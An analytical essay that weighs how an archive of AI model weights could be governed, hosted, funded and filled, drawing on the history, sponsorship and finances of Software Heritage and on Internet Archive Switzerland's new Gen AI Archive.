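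The range of sponsors also helps keep the archive neutral. Intel and Huawei both supported it in 2017, so neither American nor Chinese industry could regard it as the other's project.

A model archive would face stronger pressure than Software Heritage, because its sponsors and depositors would often be the same companies. A developer with a seat on the board might learn when a rival planned to deposit a model, or try to delay a researcher whose results made its own old model look bad. Excluding all developers from governance would avoid this, but it would give them less reason to trust the archive with their weights.

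One compromise, modelled on the React Foundation, would let the developers who deposit models help oversee an archive's budget and security while a committee without any of their employees decided which researchers got access. React, a programming library for building user interfaces, came out of Meta, and its new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation. React (2026) lists eight founding members, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, each with a representative on the board. The board does not control the library's technical direction, which stays with the people who write and maintain it. The arrangement is very new, and its technical leadership council was still provisional in February 2026. It also concerns code that anyone can copy, so Meta and Huawei risk little by sharing a board.

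### Neutral towards states?

Inria's January 2026 press release calls Software Heritage a "neutral and non-commercial" archive, and its headline describes the archive as strategic infrastructure for digital sovereignty. In the release, Sportisse says the archive is critical to "our digital sovereignty" because it protects against one day losing access to source code. The archive's activity report calls it a strategic pillar for digital sovereignty in Europe and quotes Emmanuel Macron, the French president, calling for a European initiative to build on it.

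Di Cosmo (2026) goes furthest in *Software as Critical Infrastructure*, a presentation to the European Commission. He proposes a "sovereign fallback" that would let European programmers keep building software when a foreign code registry fails, and asks the Commission to help make the archive "the EU strategic software backbone". He offers fairly good evidence of a real dependence. GitHub has a 78.5% share among the platforms that developers at the EU institutions use, against 11.1% for the EU's own. In March 2016, the loss of one small package called left-pad disrupted web software worldwide for about two and a half hours.

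There is probably a financial reason too. The slides end with a request for funding, and a government can more easily justify paying for its own security than for something that benefits everyone. But Di Cosmo also asks the Commission to avoid "balkanisation" and build on shared, open infrastructure. Henri Verdier, who was France's ambassador for digital affairs before heading the Inria Foundation, talks about "shared" sovereignty.

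For public code, the two aims fit together reasonably well. A copy in France protects Europe without taking anything away from Brazil, which can use the archive or run a full copy of its own. LNCC's *Symposium at UNESCO in Paris Charts the Future of Open Science* (2026), from Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing, gives this as a reason to take part, since the country could still get critical software during a conflict. The laboratory presents Brazil's neutrality as an advantage in a partner. It also reports that the initiative has so far been largely limited to Europe. Anyone can read the archive, but most of the people who control it are in one country and most of its partners are in Europe.

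Neutrality and sovereignty conflict when the files are secret. If France holds the only outside copy of an American company's model, its government might want to use that copy in a serious dispute. "Sovereign fallback" would then mean running the archived model without the developer's permission. Officials might have a good argument for doing so, for instance if the company had suddenly cut off a service that hospitals depended on. But a developer that foresaw this would never deposit the model. An archive of closed weights would therefore have to give up the sovereignty argument in its fundraising, even though that argument seems to work well on European governments.

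### Would American and Chinese developers use a French host?

American and Chinese companies probably wouldn't deposit recent closed-weight models in an archive hosted in France. An American company would worry about French state access, its own government's reaction and the damage from a leak. A Chinese company would have the same worries and might also be concerned that France is an ally of the United States. Each would also worry about what the other could learn from a shared archive.

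It is more realistic to start with retired models that open-weight models have since matched, because a developer gives up little by depositing them. The problem is also smaller for Chinese developers than it first appears, because many of their leading models have open weights, which the archive can copy without anyone having to trust it with secret material.

A company would need to check export law before depositing a closed-weight model. Putting the weights on a French server counts as an export even if no physical object leaves the country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, that controlled weights directly for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with an exception for recipients headquartered in France and other close allies. In May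 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

That left the older, more general American controls, which restrict transfers to sanctioned countries and people and for certain military uses. It is unclear whether any control written specifically for weights has replaced the rule, so a depositor's lawyers would have to check the law on the day of the transfer. Even after the weights had arrived, a new rule might stop the archive from giving access to a researcher in a third country or sending a copy to a partner there.

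European law would apply when a model left the EU. The EU's dual-use regulation covers electronic transfers of sensitive software and technology. Its control list does not name model weights as such, but national authorities can demand a licence for unlisted items with a military or weapons use. If weights were added to the list, the archive might need the French government's permission to return a model to the American company that deposited it. A Chinese depositor would have to check China's catalogue of restricted technology exports, which has covered some speech and language AI since 2020.

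These rules limit what a neutral host can promise because, whatever the host's legal form, the depositor's government can prevent a deposit before it happens.

### Four kinds of host compared

Actu Alt Plus' *Qui possède GitHub, GitLab et Hugging Face* (2026) surveyed the ownership of twelve code and model platforms and found twelve different legal entities, including listed companies, private companies, associations and a public institution. For a model archive, it is useful to compare hosts by who could force them to act against their mandate. The answers below describe the usual position, and the details would depend on the country and the founding documents.

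| Host | Who could force a release of weights? | Who could force a deletion? | Who could force it to refuse a deposit or a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Its government, by law or pressure, and its courts | Its government and its courts | Its government, including through budgets and appointments |
| Independent foundation | Governments and courts where it keeps its office, staff or servers | The same governments and courts, or its own board | The same governments through sanctions law, or a donor it cannot afford to lose |
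| Consortium of universities | Governments and courts in any country where a member holds a usable copy | Each country for the copy on its territory | Each government for its own universities |
| Treaty body | Its member states together, if the treaty protects it from national courts | Its member states together | Its member states together |

A public institute is the quickest kind of host to set up, since it already has staff, buildings and a reputation. It is also the easiest for one government to influence. Inria has hosted Software Heritage generously, and its exposure to government influence has done no visible harm to an archive of public code, but the same exposure would put off many developers of closed-weight models.

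An independent foundation would free the archive from the institute's control but leave it subject to the state. In France, the strongest form is a foundation with recognised public utility. The government grants this recognition by decree after review by the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, according to the *Guide de la fondation de coopération scientifique* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2024). It can withdraw the recognition in the same way, according to extracts from the 1987 law that the Conseil d'État (2026) reproduced for an examination. Other countries make it easier to create a foundation, but none exempts foundations from its courts.

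A second legal entity abroad could help a model archive survive a hostile decision in one country. OSGeo (2026), a foundation for open-source mapping software with an entity in the United States, has created another in the Netherlands with the same name and mission, partly because European governments want local partners. But American courts can order an organisation to produce data that it controls abroad, so the archive's entities would need to be separate in practice, with neither able to unlock the other's copy. Otherwise, the second entity would give another government a way to obtain the archive's data.

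A consortium of universities resists deletion well, because no single government can reach every copy. This has almost no downside for public code, but it is a serious drawback for secret weights, since a court or a thief needs to succeed with only one member to obtain them. Universities also change their priorities, and a rector who has to cut costs may stop supporting an archive that a predecessor championed. French law lets several institutions form a scientific cooperation foundation, a single legal person, which would at least make it clear who was responsible.

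A treaty body offers the best protection from national courts, because treaties often make an international organisation's premises and archives inviolable. A treaty archive for AI models might last for decades, but it would be so slow to create that the models researchers need now would be gone before the negotiations finished. The most important governments might also refuse to join, and member states can make a treaty body exclude part of its community. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a treaty body with a strong tradition of working across political divides, but its member states ended most of its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine.

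An independent foundation is probably the best host for closed weights. Universities could appoint part of its board, as long as most of those universities did not hold usable copies of the weights. Depositors could keep a share of the decryption keys for a fixed period, so that no court could get a readable model from the archive alone. This arrangement would weaken the archive as a safeguard against the developer's failure, so another party would need to hold a replacement share.

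If the founders still need a public institute to host the archive for its first few years, they should agree beforehand on how the archive will leave. The agreement should set a latest date for independence and require the host to hand over the name, the contracts, the equipment and any staff who want to go. Software Heritage arranged something similar for contributions to its own software, but its published documents contain no such promise for the trademark. Until the archive is independent, it should accept only open-weight models and closed-weight models whose release would do little harm, because the host's government could gain access to any model it holds.

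## Paying for the archive without depending on the developers

A model archive needs funding every year, and the companies with the most money to spare are the ones whose models it would hold. Software Heritage has had a milder version of this problem for ten years. It has raised money from governments, universities and technology companies, though much less than it wants, and it doesn't appear to publish how much comes from each.

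### Who pays for Software Heritage

Inria provided the initial funding for Software Heritage. At the launch in 2016, the French newspaper L'Usine digitale reported that Inria had set aside €500,000 a year for three years. Pépin (2018), a journalist who interviewed Di Cosmo for a French technology site, put the whole budget at €800,000 to €1 million a year. Nearly half still came from Inria, which fits the earlier figure. The team then had about ten members, six of them full-time. It has since doubled, and the archive holds six times as many files, so the 2018 budget is badly out of date, but no newer total seems to be public.

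Other French public bodies joined later. The CNRS, France's national research centre, has contributed €100,000 a year since about 2020. Ouvrir la science's *Research Data Alliance and Software Heritage supported by SCOSS* (2024) reports €450,000 from the National Fund for Open Science for 2020 to 2023. The fund's page on its grant to the Inria Foundation lists €300,000 for 2020 to 2022, which the larger sum probably includes. The research ministry behind the fund is also a sponsor, but its sponsorship may be the same money.

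The biggest grants are for particular projects. In 2025 the Sloan Foundation gave $575,000 for tools that help universities keep track of the software their staff write. *It's time to build a Code Commons* (Di Cosmo, 2025) puts the funding for CodeCommons, the French project to prepare code for AI training, at €5 million over 30 months. That is €2 million a year, at least twice the archive's entire budget in 2018. But *CodeCommons* (Software Heritage, 2025) lists ten French and Italian partners, and the archive's share is not public. Project grants can pay engineers, but only to build what the funder asked for, and the money stops when the project ends.

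Software Heritage (2026) announced in January that it would systematically archive the projects supported by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software. The announcement mentions no payment, so the agency may not be another source of income for the archive.

Sponsorship is the only large source of income with a price list. Software Heritage's *Sponsorship program* sets out five levels, and a 2023–2024 Software Heritage brochure describes the benefits of most of them. Each level includes the benefits of the levels below it. The last column lists the sponsors named on the archive's website in June 2026.

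| Level | Minimum per year | What the level adds | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | €250,000 | Strategic advisory board | IBM, Microsoft, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Platinum | €100,000 | Compliance working group; technical advisory board from €150,000; a part in keeping the platform stable from €200,000 | CEA, CNRS, Huawei, Infosys, French research ministry |
| Gold | €50,000 | General assembly | Google, Open Invention Network, Université de Paris |
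| Silver | €25,000 | Depositing code | AdaCore, GitHub, French government digital directorate, a Canadian library consortium, Sorbonne Université, Università di Pisa |
| Bronze | €10,000 | A mention on the website | Five French and Italian academic bodies |

At these minimum prices, the 22 sponsors would bring in €1.6 million a year. The true figure could be higher, because some may pay more than the minimum, or lower, because universities can ask for a reduced fee and some supporters contribute work instead of cash, as the French search company Qwant did in 2018. List prices were a poor guide to income that year. Ten sponsors paying the advertised entry price of €100,000 would have covered the entire budget, yet Inria was still paying nearly half of it.

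Sponsors can leave quickly because each sponsorship lasts only one year. Software Heritage's "Hall of fame" lists 14 names, apparently former sponsors. They include Intel and Société Générale, which were main sponsors in 2018. Hugging Face and ServiceNow are there too, although they led StarCoder2, the best-known use of the archive for AI. Some departures may mean little (IBM owns Red Hat, which is also in the hall), but only one of the three main sponsors from 2018 is still on the current list.

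Libraries pay less and have less influence. Software Heritage's *Archives and Libraries Interest Group Members* lists membership at €2,000 to €50,000 a year, with a 25% discount for institutions that pay through a consortium. The cheapest level includes access to a mailing list, and the more expensive ones add training and a help desk. The archive's activity report shows 26 supporting institutions in Canada, Australia, Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe.

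The same Software Heritage report has pages on sponsors, ambassadors and staff but no income or spending figures. Without a total, outsiders can't tell whether Inria now pays a tenth of the budget or half, or how many engineers the archive would lose if Microsoft stopped sponsoring it. This is a minor failing for an archive of public code, but an archive of AI models would need to publish every contribution each year, including free computing and seconded staff valued at market price, so that users could judge whether its funders had power over it.

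### Appeals that fell short

Libraries and research funders could give Software Heritage an income that depends on neither Inria nor industry. In November 2023, the Global Sustainability Coalition for Open Science Services (SCOSS) chose the archive for its next appeal, in which supporters pledge a yearly donation for three years (Software Heritage, 2023). Its selection also suggests that the archive's finances were weak, since the coalition accepts only non-commercial services "on unsound financial footing", according to the Digital Repository of Ireland's *SCOSS Pledging Round Open* (2025).

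The target was €900,000. A May 2026 copy of the coalition's home page, SCOSS's *Helping secure the vital infrastructure on which open science depends*, lists €133,750 raised, or 15%. This figure is provisional because the copy is on an unrelated web address. The page seems to have been kept up to date, because the totals for several other services had risen since a February copy, though Software Heritage's had not. Over three years, €133,750 is about €45,000 a year, less than the price of one Gold sponsorship.

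Software Heritage had raised the smallest share of its target among the nine services on the page, but most of the others were also far short. Together they wanted €6.1 million and had raised €1.6 million. LA Referencia, a network of Latin American research repositories, had raised the largest share, 52%, but its target was much smaller. Episciences, a French platform for academic journals, got 20% of its three-year target in the first year from 22 institutions and five consortia, and CCSD's *Strengthening the sustainability of open science* (2025) reports that the money helped to create one new post. SCOSS says it has raised over €6.4 million for nearly 20 organisations since 2017. That averages roughly €320,000 each over about eight years, which is helpful but not enough to run an archive.

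In March 2026 Di Cosmo urged the European Commission to "unlock funding now to close the gap", and put the sum at about €20 to 40 million. In his Software Heritage slides for an OECD workshop the same month, he said the archive would need twenty times its present resources for its next stage, automatic recovery when a code registry fails. If both figures describe the same plan, the archive now runs on €1 to 2 million a year. That would fit the estimate from sponsor prices, but the slides are too brief to be strong evidence. The Commission doesn't appear to have committed any money so far.

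All the large sums in this history have been tied to something a government wants, such as AI training data or protection from foreign platforms. Appeals for preservation alone have raised little. Founders of a model archive can expect the same, and might raise more by offering governments a place to investigate accidents involving old models than by appealing to the interests of future historians.

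### Sponsors that build AI

All three Diamond sponsors develop AI models. Microsoft and IBM also sell AI services to businesses, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Software Heritage's *Technology Innovation Institute (TII)* (2026) quotes the institute's chief AI researcher as saying, when it joined, that the collaboration would help "accelerate the development of responsible AI models". Huawei and Google also build models, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells an AI coding assistant. At the minimum prices, these six sponsors provide €925,000 of the €1.6 million, or 58%. Including Infosys, an IT company that sells AI services, raises the share to 64%.

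Amazon's position is less clear. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, published a statement of support in June 2025 that gave no sponsorship level or amount (Software Heritage's *Amazon Web Services*, 2025). It was not on the sponsor list a year later, though an Amazon engineer sits on the archive's advisory board.

These companies have a commercial reason to care about the collection. In Software Heritage's interview *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), Di Cosmo said that about 10% of the training data for a good AI model needs to be source code, even if the model isn't meant for programming, and that the archive is a primary source of that code. Software Heritage has built a product around this interest, its *Membership Program Source Code & AI*, which offered AI developers their own working group from €100,000 a year and recommended a three-year commitment.

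None of this does much damage to an archive of public code, because Microsoft has no more reason than Inria to hide or alter that code. The sponsors do influence what the archive does next, such as whether its engineers spend a year on AI datasets or on rescuing old code. That is a real drawback, but outsiders can see it and complain about it.

In 2018 the archive stored one of its three copies with a sponsor, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Di Cosmo, who had written a book attacking Microsoft twenty years earlier, told Pépin that he had been wary at first. The arrangement made sense for public code because it put one copy on different technology from the others. A model archive that did the same would give Microsoft its competitors' weights and have to rely entirely on encryption to keep them secret.

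A model archive would also hold evidence about its own funders. For example, a hospital researcher might want to show that a model from 2025 kept giving dangerous advice about drug doses after its developer announced a fix. The model could be long retired, with the only copy outside the company held by an archive that gets a fifth of its budget from that company. The archive's staff could delay the research without deleting anything, by taking eight months over the application or giving a different old model the computers first. From outside, this would look like an ordinary backlog, and the staff might sincerely believe it was one.

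A similar problem could arise if a copyright owner wanted to check a model for memorised passages, or if a rival doubted a developer's published test scores. In both cases, a developer that funded the archive would benefit from delaying access to the model, whereas Microsoft has little to gain from delaying access to a public program.

There are still some reasons to take developers' money. They can afford it, they create the problem by retiring models, and a developer that wants credit for openness needs the archive to be seen as credible. But that last incentive is weakest when a finding would badly hurt the developer, which is when the archive's independence matters most.

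### What a model archive would cost

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Five hundred such models take up 1 petabyte, and three copies of them take up 3 petabytes, the size Di Cosmo gave for Software Heritage in March 2026. Storing identical parts only once would save little space, because different models' weights have few parts in common.

The budget below is for an archive of that size that holds closed weights and lets researchers query them. The prices are round assumptions that a founder would have to replace with suppliers' quotations, but they are good enough to show which items matter.

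| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3,000 terabytes at $60 each | $0.2 million | 3% |
| Staff | 20 people at $120,000 each, including taxes and overheads | $2.4 million | 33% |
| Security | 15 people at $80,000 each, plus $800,000 for equipment and outside testing | $2.0 million | 28% |
| Running models | Five models at a time, all year | $2.1 million | 29% |
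| Law, insurance and audit | Lump sum | $0.5 million | 7% |
| Total | | $7.2 million | 100% |

The staff number is copied from Software Heritage. The security budget covers one post at each of three sites. Each post is staffed day and night all year, which takes about five people. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service could cost several times more.

Running a model is expensive because the computer has to hold all the weights in the memory of its AI chips. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, a 2-terabyte model needs at least eleven chips. In practice it needs sixteen, because the chips usually come in machines of eight and the model also needs working space. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, running the model costs $48 an hour, or about $420,000 if it runs all year. Running five models at a time would give each of the 500 models three and a half days a year. Keeping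 all of them running constantly would cost $210 million a year.

Storage is a small share of the total cost under almost any assumption. Even at $250 a terabyte, four times the price in the table, it would be only about a tenth of the total. The cost of running models depends much more on the assumptions. If the typical model had five trillion weights, storage would rise to $0.9 million and running to $10.5 million, more than everything else together. Storing each weight in one byte would halve both costs, but it can change a model's answers slightly, which is a problem for an archive meant for checking published results. The problem doesn't arise if the developer served the model to its customers in that form.

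Advocates of preserving weights estimate that storing one model, including spare copies, costs about $10,000 over thirty years. The budget above gives a similar figure, since six terabytes at $60 per terabyte come to $360 a year, or $10,800 over thirty years. But the estimate was for a developer keeping its own weights, and a developer already has engineers, guards and computers. An outside archive has to pay for those, which brings its cost to $14,400 per model per year, forty times the cost of storage alone. Running a model, rather than just storing it, would use up the $10,000 in less than nine days.

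A founder can avoid much of this expense by offering less. A dark archive, which keeps weights but gives no ordinary access, needs perhaps half the staff and no chips for researchers, so it might cost $3.9 million a year. An archive that collected only open-weight models could also do without most of the security, since anyone can already download the files. With five employees, it might cost under $1 million a year, about what Software Heritage was spending in 2018. That would be a realistic first stage, and it would give the founders published accounts to show to the developers of closed models.

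Researchers could cover part of the cost of running models. Repeating a ten-hour experiment would cost $480 at the rate above, which a funded laboratory can usually afford. Charging users works less well if the archive buys its own locked-down machines to keep the weights away from cloud companies, because idle machines still cost money. Even if users paid the whole $2.1 million, the archive would have to raise another $5.1 million a year, well over twice what Software Heritage's sponsors pay at minimum prices.

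### Taking money without giving up control

The simplest protection is to cap the archive's income from developers, perhaps at 10% from any one company, including its subsidiaries, and 30% from AI developers as a group. At minimum sponsorship prices, Microsoft, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute each provide more than 15% of Software Heritage's sponsorship, so such a cap would have an effect. However, a developer's share can rise without the developer paying more. If an archive with an income of $5 million, including $1.5 million from developers, lost a $1 million public grant, the developers' share would rise from 30% to 37.5%. To get back under the cap, the archive would have to return about $430,000 in the same year that it lost the grant. A grace period of two or three years would help, but it would suspend the cap when the archive was most dependent on developers.

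Developers could instead pay into a pooled fund, with libraries and research funders deciding how much to pass on. No company could then threaten to withhold a particular payment from the archive. Voluntary pools are hard to fill, as SCOSS shows, because every institution benefits whether or not it contributes. A pool of AI developers would have a different problem, because there are so few leading companies that everybody would know who had left and roughly how much money the pool would lose. Pledges for several years with long notice periods would slow departures, which may be the most a pool can achieve.

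An endowment would free the archive from annual fundraising. If it could safely spend 4% of its capital each year, it would need about $128 million to cover the $5.1 million. Software Heritage has mentioned an endowment as a long-term aim since its early years, but doesn't seem to have one. The people most able to give a model archive that much are those who became rich from AI. Donors who have already handed over the money can't threaten to withdraw it, which reduces the risk of relying on them. But the endowment's investments could also tie it to the industry, because an ordinary stock market fund holds many shares in AI companies and their suppliers. A collapse of the industry would then shrink the endowment just as failing developers needed somewhere to send their weights. The trustees would have to avoid those shares and accept a lower return in good years.

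A government could also impose a levy on developers, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. Split between five large companies, $5.1 million is about $1 million each, a small sum for companies of that size. Developers would get no favours in return for a compulsory payment, so in theory this is the cleanest solution. But passing the law could take years, the levy would miss developers with no business in the country, and a later government could continue the levy but spend the money on something else. It would also tie the archive to one state, which an independent foundation is supposed to avoid.

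A deposit fee would provide some of the benefit of a levy without requiring a law. The developer would make one non-refundable payment, perhaps $100,000, for each closed-weight model. That would cover thirty years of storage and leave nearly $90,000 towards security. Because the developer would pay before researchers had studied the model, it could not withdraw the money if they found something embarrassing, though it could still threaten to deposit nothing more. A fee also gives reluctant developers another excuse not to deposit, so the archive should be ready to waive it for small companies and for any developer about to go bankrupt.

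No single source of funding would be enough. The most workable mix is probably for research funders in several countries to pay for staff and security, deposit fees to cover storage, and users to pay for the hours they use, supplemented by capped gifts from developers and a slowly growing endowment. The archive could also publish the dates on which it received and decided each access request, along with the developer concerned but not the applicant's name. This would reveal delays that favoured a funder, at almost no cost.

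The archive should have at least a year of fixed costs in reserve, about $5 million, before it accepts its first closed-weight model. Developers would be trusting it to guard their weights for decades, and it cannot promise that if its only funding is sponsorships that come up for renewal every year.

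## Getting models into the archive

Software Heritage has collected 28 billion files with very little negotiation, because the code it archives is already on public websites. A model archive could collect open-weight models in much the same way, but it would have to persuade developers one at a time to deposit closed-weight models.

### How Software Heritage collects code

Collection starts with programs called listers, which fetch a hosting site's catalogue of public projects and record the address of each one. Other programs, called loaders, then copy each project's files and the history of who changed what and when, skipping any file the archive already has. Software Heritage's *Development*, the guide to the archive's own software, lists separate loaders for Git, Mercurial, Subversion, CVS and Bazaar, which programmers use to record changes to their code.

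A scheduler sets the time of each project's next visit. Software Heritage reports an average interval of a few days to a couple of weeks. After the first visit, a loader fetches only what has changed.

People can also ask the archive to visit a single project by submitting its address through Save Code Now. If the project is on a site the archive already knows, loading starts without anyone's approval. Otherwise a member of staff or a volunteer "ambassador" reviews the request first, usually within a few days. Add Forge Now takes requests for a whole hosting site, or forge, and lets the archive find new projects there by itself. The archive limits its download speed to avoid overloading small servers.

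Authors have almost no part in getting their code archived. Save Code Now doesn't check whether a project has a licence, and the archive advises owners who don't want their projects copied to make them private. It also says that rejecting an Add Forge Now request wouldn't protect them, since anyone could still submit the site's projects one by one.

An institution that has an arrangement with Software Heritage can deposit code directly, with a description attached. HAL, the French national repository for research papers, passes on researchers' software this way. Deposits make up only a very small part of the collection.

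Copying without permission still depends on the hosting sites' tolerance. According to heise's *Humanity's Memory*, The New York Times and a growing number of other publishers block the crawlers of the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, because they fear that AI companies will train on the copies. A model platform could block a model archive too, so it would be sensible to build good relations with the platforms early.

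### Copying open-weight models

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, and many Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's similar platform. Each model on Hugging Face sits in a Git repository, like an ordinary software project. Because Git handles very large files poorly, Hugging Face stores the weights separately and replaces each weight file in the repository with a short text file that records its hash and length. If Software Heritage used an ordinary Git loader, it would copy the documentation, the settings and these text files but miss the weights.

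Software Heritage also limits the size of individual files. Its FAQ doesn't give a figure, but its loaders have typically skipped anything over about 100 megabytes and recorded only the file's hash and the reason for leaving it out. At two bytes per weight, 100 megabytes holds 50 million weights, less than half the 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Neither the FAQ nor the archive's list of software components mentions model weights, so Software Heritage apparently doesn't collect them.

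A loader that fetches model weights would be fairly simple to write. It would read the short text file that refers to the weights, download them, and check that the hash matches. Downloading a 2-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Speed matters more for models than for most code. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already copied it under its permissive licence put it back online. An archive that visited every week or two would probably have missed it. A model archive could check the pages of the few dozen leading developers every hour at almost no cost. If a developer withdrew a model for safety reasons, keeping a copy without offering it for download seems a reasonable compromise.

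#### What the licences allow

The easiest models to archive have permissive licences that are also common in free software. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. An archive can copy these models and pass them on as long as it keeps the copyright and licence notices.

Licences that developers write themselves need more care. Meta lets people redistribute its Llama models with a copy of the licence, but for Llama 4 it withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union, because the models process images as well as text. An archive hosted by Inria would seem to be excluded, but one in Switzerland would not. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has released some weights for non-commercial use only. A non-profit archive could probably keep these, but it would have to pass the restriction on to its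 users.

Many uploads have no licence, or one that the uploader had no right to choose. Labelling a modified Llama model Apache 2.0, for example, doesn't change Meta's terms. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled, since no person wrote the numbers. The archive could reasonably keep models whose licensing is unclear but not redistribute them until somebody has checked. Some developers also make people accept conditions or apply for approval before downloading a model, and an archive that accepts those conditions can't do so on its readers' behalf.

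The archive should refuse leaked weights unless the developer agrees, because it can't be seen collecting stolen secrets if it hopes other companies will give it theirs. This could mean turning away models that historians would want, such as Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights were leaked in March 2023 after Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. A crawler can't recognise a leak, which is a good reason to copy Software Heritage's practice of having a person review requests from unfamiliar sources.

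#### Choosing among millions of uploads

Software Heritage can try to keep everything because source code is small. A model archive that kept three copies of two million models, averaging 10 gigabytes each, would need 60 petabytes of storage, which would cost $3.6 million a year at the price assumed earlier. Keeping three copies of five thousand carefully chosen models of 200 gigabytes each would cost $180,000 a year.

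Most uploads are variations on a much smaller number of original models. Some are fine-tuned versions, trained further for a particular purpose. Others are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, or adapters, which are small files of changes to an original. Adapters are useless if the original disappears.

An archive should therefore start with every model that a developer trained from scratch. It could then add any variant that a scientific paper names, followed by the variants that other people have most often built on. Download counts are a poorer guide because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. A random sample of the rest, perhaps one in a thousand, would show historians what ordinary users were making, including failures that no expert would have picked.

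The programmer antirez gives another reason to start with the large originals. He expects attempts to preserve the whole internet to fail because they cost a lot and earn nothing, and he regards a large model such as DeepSeek V3 as a compressed, imperfect copy of the internet. He argues that keeping published weights from getting lost is a much simpler task. He is right, but that isn't a reason to preserve fewer web pages, because a model can invent a plausible page that never existed, and a reader with no original to check it against couldn't tell.

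### What outsiders can record of a closed model

Crawlers can't reach a closed model's weights, but anyone with an account can ask the model questions and save the answers. The Internet Archive already does this on a small scale. Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content (Including Google's AI Overviews)*, a summary of a November 2025 CNN profile, describes staff writing hundreds of questions and prompts to record how people get news from chatbots.

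A larger version would still be cheap. An archive could ask a model 10,000 questions, ten times each because the answers vary. If each answer ran to 500 tokens, or word fragments, the total would be about 50 million tokens, which would cost $750 at $15 per million. The text would fit on a memory stick. The archive could repeat this every month and show when a model's answers changed, even if its name stayed the same.

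Researchers can't put new questions to a recording. If a researcher in 2035 suspects that a 2026 model gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in dialect, they will probably have no way to check unless someone tested for it in 2026. Recorded answers also don't show how the model arrived at them. They are a poor replacement for the model, but they are well worth collecting now for every closed model, because the chance ends when the developer retires it.

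### Internet Archive Switzerland and the Gen AI Archive

The nearest thing to a model archive is a new project in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Internet Archive Switzerland launched on 5 May 2026 at the city's Abbey Archives, according to *Launch of Internet Archive Switzerland*, a notice from Lenz & Staehelin, the law firm that helped set it up. It is a Swiss non-profit foundation, and its executive director is Roman Griesfelder. It shares the mission of the Internet Archive in San Francisco but operates independently, alongside sister organisations in Canada and Europe.

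The foundation began with two projects, one on endangered archives and one on generative AI. The second, the Gen AI Archive, is a partnership with the School of Computer Science at the University of St. Gallen. Damian Borth, a professor there, leads the project. In its announcement, the Internet Archive wrote that the partners "aim to begin archiving AI models", which suggests they held none at launch.

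The project seems meant to preserve both weights and recorded answers. heise reports that it plans to archive both the models and their output. Mazin (2026), in *Internet Archive creates a Swiss foundation to save archives*, describes snapshots of AI models and of "their responses, knowledge, and behaviors", a phrase that would also fit a collection without weights. Borth's earlier research makes it plausible that weights will be included. His group has published "model zoos", collections of tens of thousands of small trained networks, and studies what can be learned directly from weights. However, those networks were the group's own and were tiny compared with a frontier model.

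Seven months after the launch, no list of archived models or agreement with a developer appears to be public. The project may have collected some open-weight models without announcing it, but there is no sign that it has any closed models.

The outcome of the planned UNESCO conference is just as unclear. The foundation announced a conference on endangered archives for November 2026 in Paris, which would have had little to do with AI models. No report of it appears to have come out by early December. The Digital Preservation Coalition (2026), a membership body for archives and libraries, reported that William Kilbride spoke at a reception given by the Swiss ambassador to UNESCO on World Digital Preservation Day, in early November. Its post doesn't mention Internet Archive Switzerland, and the reception may have been unrelated.

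The foundation looks promising as a home for open-weight models. It is legally independent, it has a university partner that understands weights, and its location outside the European Union avoids the problem with Llama 4. Developers of closed models would find it harder to trust. Internet Archive Switzerland's page on endangered collections, *Endangered Archives* (2026), rejects "dark archives" on the grounds that "history should not be hidden". That principle is admirable for documents rescued from a war, but it conflicts with the secrecy a company would need for its deposit. The foundation has not said whether the principle applies to AI models. The name it shares with the Internet Archive may also worry company lawyers, since American publishers sued that organization in 2020 for lending out scanned books and won.

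### Why a developer would hand over closed weights

A government could in theory make deposit compulsory. Publishers in many countries must give the national library a copy of each book. In 1992 France extended this duty to software, including expert systems and other products of artificial intelligence, but only when the publisher distributes them on a physical medium such as a disk. The duty therefore does not cover models that customers use over the internet.

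Newer AI laws deal with access to models instead of deposit, and their access provisions are limited. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for outside researchers' access, while British and American proposals were not binding. The Act does allow the European Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the inspectors don't keep a copy. No country appears to require developers to deposit their models, so for now deposits would have to be voluntary.

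Depositing a model would make a developer's promise to preserve it more credible. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, and a deposit would extend that commitment beyond the life of the company. This benefit matters less to a developer that has made no such promise.

Old models are also useful for safety research. A commenter on Vale's post about lost models points out that theories of why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals predict how models should differ, and that testing those predictions requires several separately trained models, including old ones. A developer that cares about safety would benefit from having outsiders do that work. But it could get most of that benefit by running its old models on its own computers for approved researchers, so this is a better argument for giving researchers access than for depositing models in an archive.

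Continuity may be the strongest commercial reason to deposit a model, because customers would pay for it. Software companies have long used escrow, in which a supplier leaves its source code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A hospital that builds its record system around a closed model has the same worry as a bank that depends on a small software firm. If large hospitals and government departments refused to sign contracts without a deposit, developers would have a commercial reason to make one. The draft mandate forbids anyone to run a deposited model for customers, so it would need an exception. This could be limited to the failed company's existing customers, for perhaps a year while they moved to another model.

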